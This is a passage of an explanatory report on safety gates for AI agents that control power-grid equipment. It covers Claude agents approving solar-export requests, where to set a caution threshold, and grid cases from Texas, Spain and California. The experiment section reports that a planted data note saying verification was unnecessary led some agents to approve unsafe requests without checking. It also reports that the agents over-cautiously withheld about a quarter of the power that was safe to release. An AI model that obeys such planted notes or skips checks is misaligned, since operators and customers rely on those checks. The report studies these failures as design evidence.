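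An independent source is useful only if the checker can interpret it. In a separate test on financial tables, one model approved 20% of wrong answers when it saw the correct table and 17% when it saw the corrupted one. A voltage limit can be checked with a simple inequality, which avoids this difficulty.

Evidence can also go out of date between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a working database by changing the data just after the last check. In 36 such runs, every gate that relied only on earlier checks by language models allowed the same 12 unsafe changes. A gate that rechecked all the conditions as the change was written allowed none. On a feeder, a requested smart-meter reading takes minutes to arrive, and the sun may come out in the meantime. Xia's study held conditions steady during each request, so it doesn't measure this risk.

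### Claude agents with and without the gate

Xia's simulator generated the requests for the gate tests. In a further experiment, three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) could approve all or part of each request, reject it, or pass it to a person. Before deciding, they could consult the estimate and the twin, take up to 12 smart-meter readings, and run one trial step.

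With false data and no gate, the agents caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests, although Xia had expected them to fail like the basic gate because they saw the same misleading estimate. A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request. The agents read smart meters in at least 89% of runs and usually noticed that the voltage was higher than the estimate. With 174 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

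| Who decides | Violations with false data | Share of the safe release carried out, sound data |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting script, no gate | 58 of 58 | 100% |
| Trusting script behind the smart-meter gate | 3 of 58 | 96% |
| Claude agents, no gate | 0 of 174 | 68–76%, depending on the model |
| Claude agents behind the smart-meter gate | 0 of 174 | 68–73% |

The cautious agents released only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power that was safe to release, mainly because they approved requests in part rather than in full. The gate lowered that share by at most 4 percentage points, so an operator who already uses a cautious agent loses little additional solar power by adding it.

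The 96% for the script probably makes the gate look better than it is. It comes from only 23 safe requests, and a gate that rejects 22% of safe requests would normally block about five of them. In Xia's follow-up experiment, a script behind the gate carried out 77% of the safe release, about as much as the agents did. So it's unclear from this evidence whether the model's restraint wastes more power than the gate does.

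The agents' checks were also voluntary, and a note in the data saying that verification was unnecessary was enough to weaken those checks. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after using all 12 readings in the wrong places, and Opus ignored the note. Wrong phase labels caused five more violations. In total, the agents' decisions led to eight violations in 330 unsafe requests, and the gate would have prevented seven of the eight.

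Written instructions were a poor substitute for the gate. When Xia put the verification rules in the prompt, none of the agents fully approved an unsafe request with false data. But violations with wrong phase labels rose from five to seven, a change too small to mean much. A script that followed the written rules exactly let six of 23 unsafe requests through, because rules simple enough for a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

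### Voluntary or compulsory use

Xia's follow-up gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version, the models could ignore it. In the other, the simulator carried out a plan only if the gate had approved exactly that plan.

| Agent and rule | Runs in which it used the gate | Violations in unsafe requests | Share of the safe release carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, voluntary | 93% | 10 of 164 | 77% |
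| Haiku, compulsory | 99.7% | 12 of 164 | 72% |
| Sonnet, voluntary | 100% | 11 of 164 | 81% |
| Sonnet, compulsory | 100% | 14 of 164 | 79% |

Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. The agents already used the gate almost every time, even after reading the misleading note. In nearly all the violations, the gate had approved the plan, usually because a phase label was wrong. In the other one, the gate's own trial step briefly pushed the voltage just over the limit.

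Improving the gate would therefore have helped these agents more than forcing them to use it. The trial step is an obvious place to start. Of 135 plans that the gate approved after a quarter-size step, 44 were unsafe, compared with one of 119 after a half-size step. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gate takes the smaller step when the voltage is already close to the limit. A larger step so close to the limit would be more informative but could cause a violation. Taking a second set of readings after the small step would be safer but slower.

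The compulsory rule matters for an agent that doesn't check. A script that never used the gate caused 72 violations under the voluntary rule and none under the compulsory one, although it then released no solar power. A cooperative agent can stop checking after an update from its supplier, so the compulsory rule is worth the small loss of 2 to 5 percentage points of safe release.

These experiments used one family of models and at most 50 different requests per condition, too few to detect small differences between the models.

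### Fixed limits and fresh data on real networks

All the smart-meter results come from one simulated feeder, where every request came from downstream of the same voltage regulator. Two Australian network companies, SA Power Networks and Victoria's AusNet, have tried a similar idea on real grids, without language models. *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (SA Power Networks, 2023) reports on their trial.

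Customers in congested parts of South Australia could choose between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW per phase, set low enough for the sunniest days, and a flexible limit of up to 10 kW. Software recalculated the flexible limits every 15 minutes from the weather and the estimated load on each local transformer. On average, flexible customers could export 10 kW, or as much as their equipment allowed, 99.4% of the time. Voltages stayed within the accepted range in more than 99.5% of five-minute daylight readings.

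AusNet recalculated its limits only once a week, from past meter data, and its customers were under some restriction about 75% of the time. Voltages at their connection points always stayed within the legal limit, and the report concludes that the calculation "could be less conservative". That is plausible, but the voltages may have stayed legal because of the restrictions. To find out, AusNet would have to relax some limits gradually and watch the voltage, much as Xia's trial step does. The two companies also had different networks and made different offers, so the age of the data may explain only part of the gap.

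A system that needs fresh data depends on a working data feed. During the trial, a faulty weather reading stopped the South Australian software, and about an hour later most sites fell back to 1.5 kW. SA Power Networks has since made flexible limits a standard option across the state. According to its *Solar Flexible Exports*, a site without an internet connection still drops to its lower limit, which is 1.5 kW per phase in most areas and zero on some rural lines.

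## What caution costs, and where to set the threshold

The South Australian fallback to 1.5 kW worked as designed, but it stopped owners from exporting power that the grid probably had room for. Losses like this are easy to overlook because nothing breaks and nobody files an incident report. In Xia's experiment, no alarm would have recorded the safe solar power that the Claude agents did not release. An owner deciding how cautious a gate should be has to weigh these losses against the harm an accident would cause.

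### The basic rule

Suppose the model proposes an action that will go wrong with probability *p*, causing a loss *L*. Falling back costs *C*, which includes the benefit the action would have brought. On average, acting loses *pL* and falling back loses *C*, so the system should act when

p × L < C, or p < C / L

For example, suppose a model that runs a cold store proposes to switch off a compressor while electricity is expensive. Leaving it on costs an extra $400, but if the store gets too warm, the owner loses $50,000 of food. The threshold is 400 / 50,000, or 0.8%, so the system should switch off the compressor if the risk of losing the food is 0.5% and leave it on if the risk is 1%.

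This assumes that the fallback always works. If it fails with probability *q* and causes a loss *M*, falling back has an expected cost of *C + qM*, and the threshold becomes

p < (C + qM) / L

The compressor might break down if it keeps running. If the chance of losing the same food to a breakdown is 0.5%, the threshold is (400 + 250) / 50,000, or 1.3%, so an action with a 1% risk is now the better choice.

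The effect is much larger when the plant is already in trouble. Suppose an overloaded line has a 60% chance of tripping unless somebody acts, and a failed switching plan would do no more damage than the trip. The rule then accepts a plan with a 60% chance of failing. A gate that required 99% confidence would block that plan and leave the line overloaded. Using one fixed threshold for every situation is therefore a mistake, because *C* and *q* both change with the state of the plant.

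Often the model can also check before deciding whether to act. Suppose a technician can inspect the cold store for $30 and always finds out whether the action is safe. Checking then costs $30, plus $400 if the action is unsafe. That is cheaper than acting without checking if the risk is above about 0.06%, and cheaper than refusing if the risk is below 92.5%. Real inspections make mistakes, which narrows this range, but a cheap and accurate inspection is usually more useful than settling whether the threshold should be 0.8% or 1.3%.

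The rule's weak point is the estimate of *p*. A language model's stated confidence is too unreliable for a threshold near 1%, so the estimate has to come from a record of similar actions or from a calculation outside the model.

### Losses that are hard to price

A utility has much less information about what a blackout would cost than the cold store's owner has about the price of the food. If the utility's estimates of *L* run from $50,000 to $5 million, and *C* is still $400, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.008% to 0.8%. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.008%, the utility would need about 37,000 trials without a failure. Few plants will ever collect that many, so the practical answer is to take such an action off the model's list.

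Deaths are even harder to value in money. Regulators put a figure on preventing a death when they compare safety measures, but many people object to using one to justify a risk. British safety law requires employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An owner could favor safety in a similar way by multiplying *L* by, say, three, which would lower the cold store's original threshold from 0.8% to about 0.27%.

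The price put on a death matters much less when either choice could lead to the same disaster. If *M* equals *L*, the threshold is *C/L + q*, which approaches *q* as *L* grows. The owner can then ask which choice makes a death less likely, without pricing it. This is the usual situation on a stressed power grid, where both a bad action and a refusal can black out a hospital. It does not apply to the furnace, which can safely stop.

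### Why most stops are needless

Like the bank's fraud check, even a good gate stops mostly harmless actions if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a model makes 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are unsafe. The gate catches all 10 and rejects 3% of the safe ones, the same rate as Xia's basic gate with sound data. It makes

10 + 0.03 × 9,990 ≈ 310 stops

About 300 of the 310, or 97%, are needless. An operator who investigates each one will find nothing wrong for weeks at a time and may start to override the gate.

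The gate can still be worth having. At the cold store's prices, 300 needless stops cost $120,000, while the 10 accidents the gate prevents would cost $500,000. The gate breaks even when the model makes about 2.4 unsafe proposals in 10,000. If a better model makes only one in 10,000, the same gate costs more than twice as much as it saves.

So a gate that suits today's model may be too strict for its successor. The owner should still keep it, because an attacker who falsifies the plant's data can raise the share of unsafe proposals from one in 10,000 to most of them. In the week of such an attack, the gate could prevent more harm than years of needless stops would cause. Instead of removing the gate, the owner should look for a way to cut the 3%.

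### Combining detectors

A system can let several detectors vote on whether to stop an action. Suppose each detector misses 1% of dangers and raises a false alarm for 2% of safe actions, and their errors are independent. If either of two detectors can stop an action, the system misses only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of dangers, but it stops 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of safe actions. Requiring both alarms before a stop reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. With three detectors, the system can stop an action when any two raise an alarm.

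The last column prices each rule over the same 10,000 proposals, 10 of them unsafe, at $400 for a needless stop and $50,000 for a missed danger:

| Rule for stopping an action | Dangers missed | Safe actions stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 2% | $85,000 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 3.96% | $158,000 |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.04% | $11,500 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | $4,900 |

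Two-of-three voting is far better than a single detector on both kinds of error, which is one reason engineers often use it in shutdown systems. Stopping whenever either of two detectors raises an alarm has the fewest misses, but at these prices it costs more than using one detector. It costs less than two-of-three voting only if an accident costs more than about $78 million. The figures leave out the cost of buying and maintaining the detectors.

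All of this assumes that the detectors fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that makes all of them miss together, such as a shared false reading. The miss rate is then about 0.11% for either of two and 0.12% for two of three. Almost all of these misses come from the shared cause, so a fourth or fifth detector of the same kind would hardly help. The second language model in the experiment by Zheng, Li and colleagues had the same limitation.

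### Extra reserves in Texas

Nobody seems to have published figures for what a language model's caution costs on a working grid. The closest evidence comes from Texas, Spain and California, where people, rather than language models, chose more cautious policies after disasters.

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze power plants and gas supplies across Texas. Millions of people lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, then adopted a policy it calls conservative operations, under which it keeps more generating capacity in reserve and more often orders plants to run when the market has not scheduled them. These orders totaled between 202 and 613 plant-hours a year in 2017–2020 and thousands every year since, according to *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026). McDonald heads the Potomac Economics team that independently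 monitors the Texas market.

The aim is to avoid a "Watch", a public notice that ERCOT nominally issues when reserves fall below 3,000 MW. Before the storm, reserves were below that level for an average of 82 hours a year. Reserves have not fallen below it since 2023, and in 2025 they averaged more than 11,000 MW. McDonald attributes most of the increase to new solar farms and batteries, although ERCOT can point to it as a success. The monitor also thinks the policy would probably not have prevented the failures during Uri.

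The dispute is about how much reserve is enough. In August 2025, McDonald and Reimers (2025), in *IMM Comments on 2026 AS Methodology*, calculated that an average of about 3.6 gigawatts of two slower reserve products would limit the chance of having to cut off customers to one in ten per year. ERCOT proposed 8.3 gigawatts. Three of its assumptions account for most of the gap:

| ERCOT's assumption | Monitor's assumption | Extra reserves from this change alone |
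|---|---|---|
| Avoid a Watch | Avoid cutting off customers | 43% |
| Forecasts made six hours ahead | Forecasts made one hour ahead | 57% |
| Batteries count for what they can sustain for four hours | One hour | 29% |
| All three together | | 133% |

As with the water tank, each assumption sounds reasonable, but the total is large. The monitor estimates that the last 3 gigawatts add no reliability. The assumption in the first row matters most for designing a gate, because it treats an early warning as the accident itself. If ERCOT wanted more safety, McDonald and Reimers suggest halving the permitted chance of cutting off customers, which would take only 10% more reserves.

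ERCOT argues that a snapshot of spare capacity understates the risk, because wind and sunshine vary and batteries run down. The monitor replies that such risks would have shown up as shortages, which have become rarer. But in the 2025 memo the monitor also concedes that its method has a weakness, because if ERCOT bought fewer reserves, fewer plants would be running, and some of the spare capacity that makes the grid look safe would disappear.

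The most expensive episode was in 2023, when ERCOT introduced a new reserve product. It paid plants to stand by, ready to respond within minutes, but rarely released them to the energy market, so costlier plants ran in their place. Insurance Journal's *Texas Got Early Warnings About Costly Grid Policy, Records Show* (2024) reports that prices reached the cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour on 20 June while a key measure of the grid's health looked relatively fine. Potomac Economics' *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2024) estimates that the product doubled real-time prices from June to December and added more than $12 billion in costs. All the energy in that market was worth $30 billion that year, according to McDonald's (2024) summary for ERCOT's board.

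Aurora Energy Research disputes this and blames the price spikes mainly on hot weather and plant breakdowns. It simulated ten expensive days that cost $10.6 billion in total and found that they would have cost $8.3 billion less if demand had stayed at ERCOT's forecast peak. Both explanations can be partly right, since holding plants back raises prices most when supply is already tight. Much of the $12 billion was a transfer from electricity buyers to generators rather than waste, so it measures the policy's cost to buyers better than its cost to Texas. Electricity retailers asked the state for permission to pass the cost on to households, according to FOX 4's *ERCOT watchdog group*.

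Since then the burden has partly shifted. A plant that runs on ERCOT's orders adds supply and lowers the market price. Shortage payments to generators fell to an average of $0.02 per megawatt-hour in 2025, and the monitor worries that investors will build too few plants as a result. State regulators approved ERCOT's 2026 method anyway but hinted that they might end conservative operations (RTO Insider, *Texas PUC Hints at Revisiting ERCOT Conservative Operations*, 2025).

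### Spain's reinforced operation

Since the blackout of April 2025, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica has kept more gas-fired plants ready to support the grid. There are more than twenty of them, and by mid-October 2025 the operator put the added cost at €317 million, according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica estimates the cost of reinforcing the electrical system* (2025). Consumers pay it through their bills. The operator says this protects against another voltage collapse, but with one blackout on record, nobody can say how likely a second would have been without the extra plants.

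People also disagree about the size of the bill. When the market's schedule would strain the network, Red Eléctrica pays some plants to run and others to stop. The cost of these corrections was rising well before the blackout:

| Year | Cost of corrections | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €724 million | |
| 2022 | €1,104 million | €380 million |
| 2023 | €1,751 million | €647 million |
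| 2024 | €2,057 million | €306 million |
| 2025 | €3,347 million | €1,290 million |

The consultancy PwC finds that average monthly costs were 55% higher in May to December 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and blames reinforced operation. Red Eléctrica (2026) replies that reinforced operation was only a minor part of the 2025 total. It instead blames the generators, which charged an average of €165 per megawatt-hour for this energy, two and a half times the ordinary market price.

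The operator's figures partly support each side. If reinforced operation continued to cost as much per month as it did up to October, it came to roughly €460 million for 2025, about 14% of the total but more than a third of the increase. Generators' prices explain little of the rise. The amount of energy in these corrections grew by 47% and the cost by 63%, so the price per unit rose by only about 11%. Most of the increase came from volume, which the operator decides, although part of that growth would have happened anyway as solar and wind farms spread.

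Redeia (2026), the operator's parent company, says reinforced operation will continue until the approved measures are in place and it is more certain that plants comply with the rules. One measure lets solar and wind farms help control voltage, so fewer gas plants have to. By July 2026, only 17% of Spain's generating plants had applied and qualified for this service. Red Eléctrica also wants new network equipment, which it expects to cut the cost of corrections by around 15%. Like the faster valve on the water tank, better equipment would let the operator be less cautious without accepting more risk.

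### Fast-trip lines and fire shutoffs in California

A power line owned by the California utility PG&E started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. As a precaution against further wildfires, PG&E now switches off lines in advance when strong, dry winds are forecast. Since 2021 it has also made the protection on many other lines much more sensitive, so that the equipment cuts the power within a tenth of a second when a branch touches a line.

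The benefit looks large. PG&E reports 80% fewer ignitions on the lines in its 2021 pilot than their average over the previous three years. PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* reports a 65% reduction for 2024. According to a PG&E fact sheet (2025), that figure compares days with an elevated risk of destructive fires against the 2018–2020 average. These are the company's own before-and-after comparisons. PG&E was also cutting back trees and strengthening lines in those years, and the weather differed, so the settings probably account for much but not all of the reduction.

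This caution causes more frequent blackouts. A sensitive line also trips when a bird or twig touches it harmlessly, and a crew may have to inspect miles of line before restoring power. In October 2021, the state regulator told PG&E that the new settings had caused more than 500 unplanned outages in about three months, affecting more than 560,000 customers. Shutting off power in advance has caused larger blackouts. According to PG&E's *Wildfire safety progress*, nine such shutoffs affected more than 2 million customers in 2019, the year the company expanded them. Michael Wara, an energy-policy researcher at Stanford University, estimated that a single shutoff that October could cost the state's economy more than $2 billion.

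Customers bore most of these losses, as spoiled food, closed shops and medical equipment without power. In 2021 the regulator penalised PG&E $106 million for its handling of the 2019 shutoffs, including failures to warn people, but most of that was bill credits the company had already given. By comparison, PG&E agreed to pay $13.5 billion to victims of several fires, including the Camp Fire.

This difference affects where a company will set its threshold. If it pays the whole of *L* but only a tenth of *C*, its best threshold is a tenth of what would be best for everyone. PG&E may still have chosen well, since the fires were terrible, but its incentives would push it toward too many outages. A plant owner who buys a gate from a supplier could have the same problem, because the supplier gets the blame for an accident while the owner pays for the needless stops.

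PG&E's newer plans try to make each shutoff less disruptive rather than less frequent. They include animal guards on equipment and more switches along the lines (BenitoLink lists both). With more switches, a fault cuts power to a shorter stretch of line and fewer customers.

### DeepMind's cooling system

Machine-learning systems that control equipment directly have faced the same trade-off for years. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind built software that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so by 2018 DeepMind and Google had let a new version control the cooling itself. The new version used neural networks trained on the data centres' records, not a language model.

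Gamble and Gao described the design in a 2018 post, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and chose the action it predicted would use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. It discarded actions it had low confidence in. The rest had to pass a check against the operators' limits and a second check by the data centre's local control system. Operators could take over at any time, and ordinary rule-based control was available to replace the AI if it failed.

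DeepMind and Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and said this gave up some energy savings for reliability. Within that range, savings still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao credited the additional data the system had learned from, and described widening the range as a future step. The controller therefore saved more energy because it got better at operating within its limits, not because they were loosened. They did not publish how much energy saving the narrow range gave up, so we can't tell whether widening it would have been worth the risk.

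Later results have been positive but smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. In 2024, Meta's engineers reported that a similar method had reduced the energy its data-centre supply fans used by 20% and its water use by 4%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't form a trend, but they give a rough idea of *C* for cooling. A fallback that switches off a controller like these gives up savings of perhaps a tenth to a third of the cooling energy for as long as it lasts, a loss that is modest over an hour but large over a year.

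### Loosening a threshold on evidence

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, accidentally loosened its threshold in 2026. Errors in its new risk model made it buy, on average, about 3,700 MW less of the two slower reserves than its approved method required. ERCOT announced the mistake on 27 July and said it had caused no reliability problems so far. McDonald and Reimers (2026), in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*, note that ERCOT issued no Watches, despite a severe winter storm and a summer peak about 6,000 MW above the old record. They conclude that ERCOT's model greatly overstates the risk, and they urge ERCOT's advisory committee to reject the plan for 2027.

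This is good evidence against a model that would have predicted many hours of shortage, but weaker evidence that the lower level is safe in the long run. If the true rate were one Watch a year, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none by late August.

The grid had other protection during those months. ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) explains that one reserve was so cheap that the market bought more of it than planned, and that new batteries provided spare capacity. ERCOT was also ordering plants to run. In *Comments on ERCOT's 2027 Ancillary Service Methodology*, Holt and Ögelman (2026) count 1,716 plant-hours of such orders up to 26 July, 64% of them for lack of capacity. In the four weeks after ERCOT discussed the error with its advisory committee, orders to make up for missing reserves came to 732 plant-hours, compared with 221 for lack of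 capacity in the four weeks before. Holt and Ögelman work for a Texas utility that owns power plants and would rather sell reserves than run on orders. Their numbers still illustrate the problem that people may respond to a looser safeguard by tightening another, so that the total amount of caution hardly changes.

A deliberate test can avoid some of this confusion. The safest way to start is shadow running, in which a looser gate runs beside the existing one and records what it would have approved, while only the existing gate controls the equipment. Suppose the looser gate would have approved 100 of the 310 proposals that the existing gate stopped. Only those 100 matter for the decision. Engineers can replay each one in a simulator using measurements that arrived later, or look for times when an operator carried out the same action by hand.

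The threshold rule determines how many such cases the owner needs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.8% of the newly approved actions are unsafe, engineers need about 370 cases, none of them unsafe. A model that makes a proposal every ten minutes takes about 70 days to produce the first 100 cases, so the test would last more than eight months. If one case is unsafe, engineers need about 590. Simulated cases are quicker to collect, but a simulator that has the same errors as the gate will approve the same unsafe actions.

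The average can also hide which conditions are dangerous. If all 370 cases come from mild weather, they justify a looser gate only in mild weather. ERCOT (2025) similarly proposed setting reserves hour by hour, with more in risky hours and less in safe ones.

Shadow running depends on a good log of rejections. For each rejection, it should record the state of the plant, the limit the action would have broken and by how much, what the gate predicted, and what the refusal probably cost. The owner can then add up the costs by rule to decide which rule to examine first. If 240 of 300 needless stops come from the age limit on one sensor's readings, a faster connection to that sensor would remove most of them without a change to the threshold.

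Once the shadow results are good enough, the owner can give the model more authority in stages. It makes sense to begin with small, easily reversed actions, because *L* is low and the owner can learn from mistakes that do little harm. For example, the cold store's owner could let the model switch off one compressor for ten minutes before allowing an hour. Changing one limit at a time makes it possible to tell which change caused a problem. The owner should also decide beforehand what will restore the stricter limit, such as one unsafe action or a rise in operators' overrides, because agreeing on this after an incident is much harder.

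Temporary limits should have an expiry date as well. Spain did this with some urgent changes to its grid's operating procedures, which lapse unless the regulator extends them. The grid operator has to justify each extension it requests, and its reports cover how voltages have behaved and what the changes have cost consumers. According to the official gazette, BOE (2025), the operator made its fourth request in December 2025. An expiry date makes somebody add up the cost of a precaution every few months, though it evidently doesn't guarantee that the precaution will end. If an owner has loosened a limit, the stricter setting should return on the expiry date unless the log still supports the looser one.
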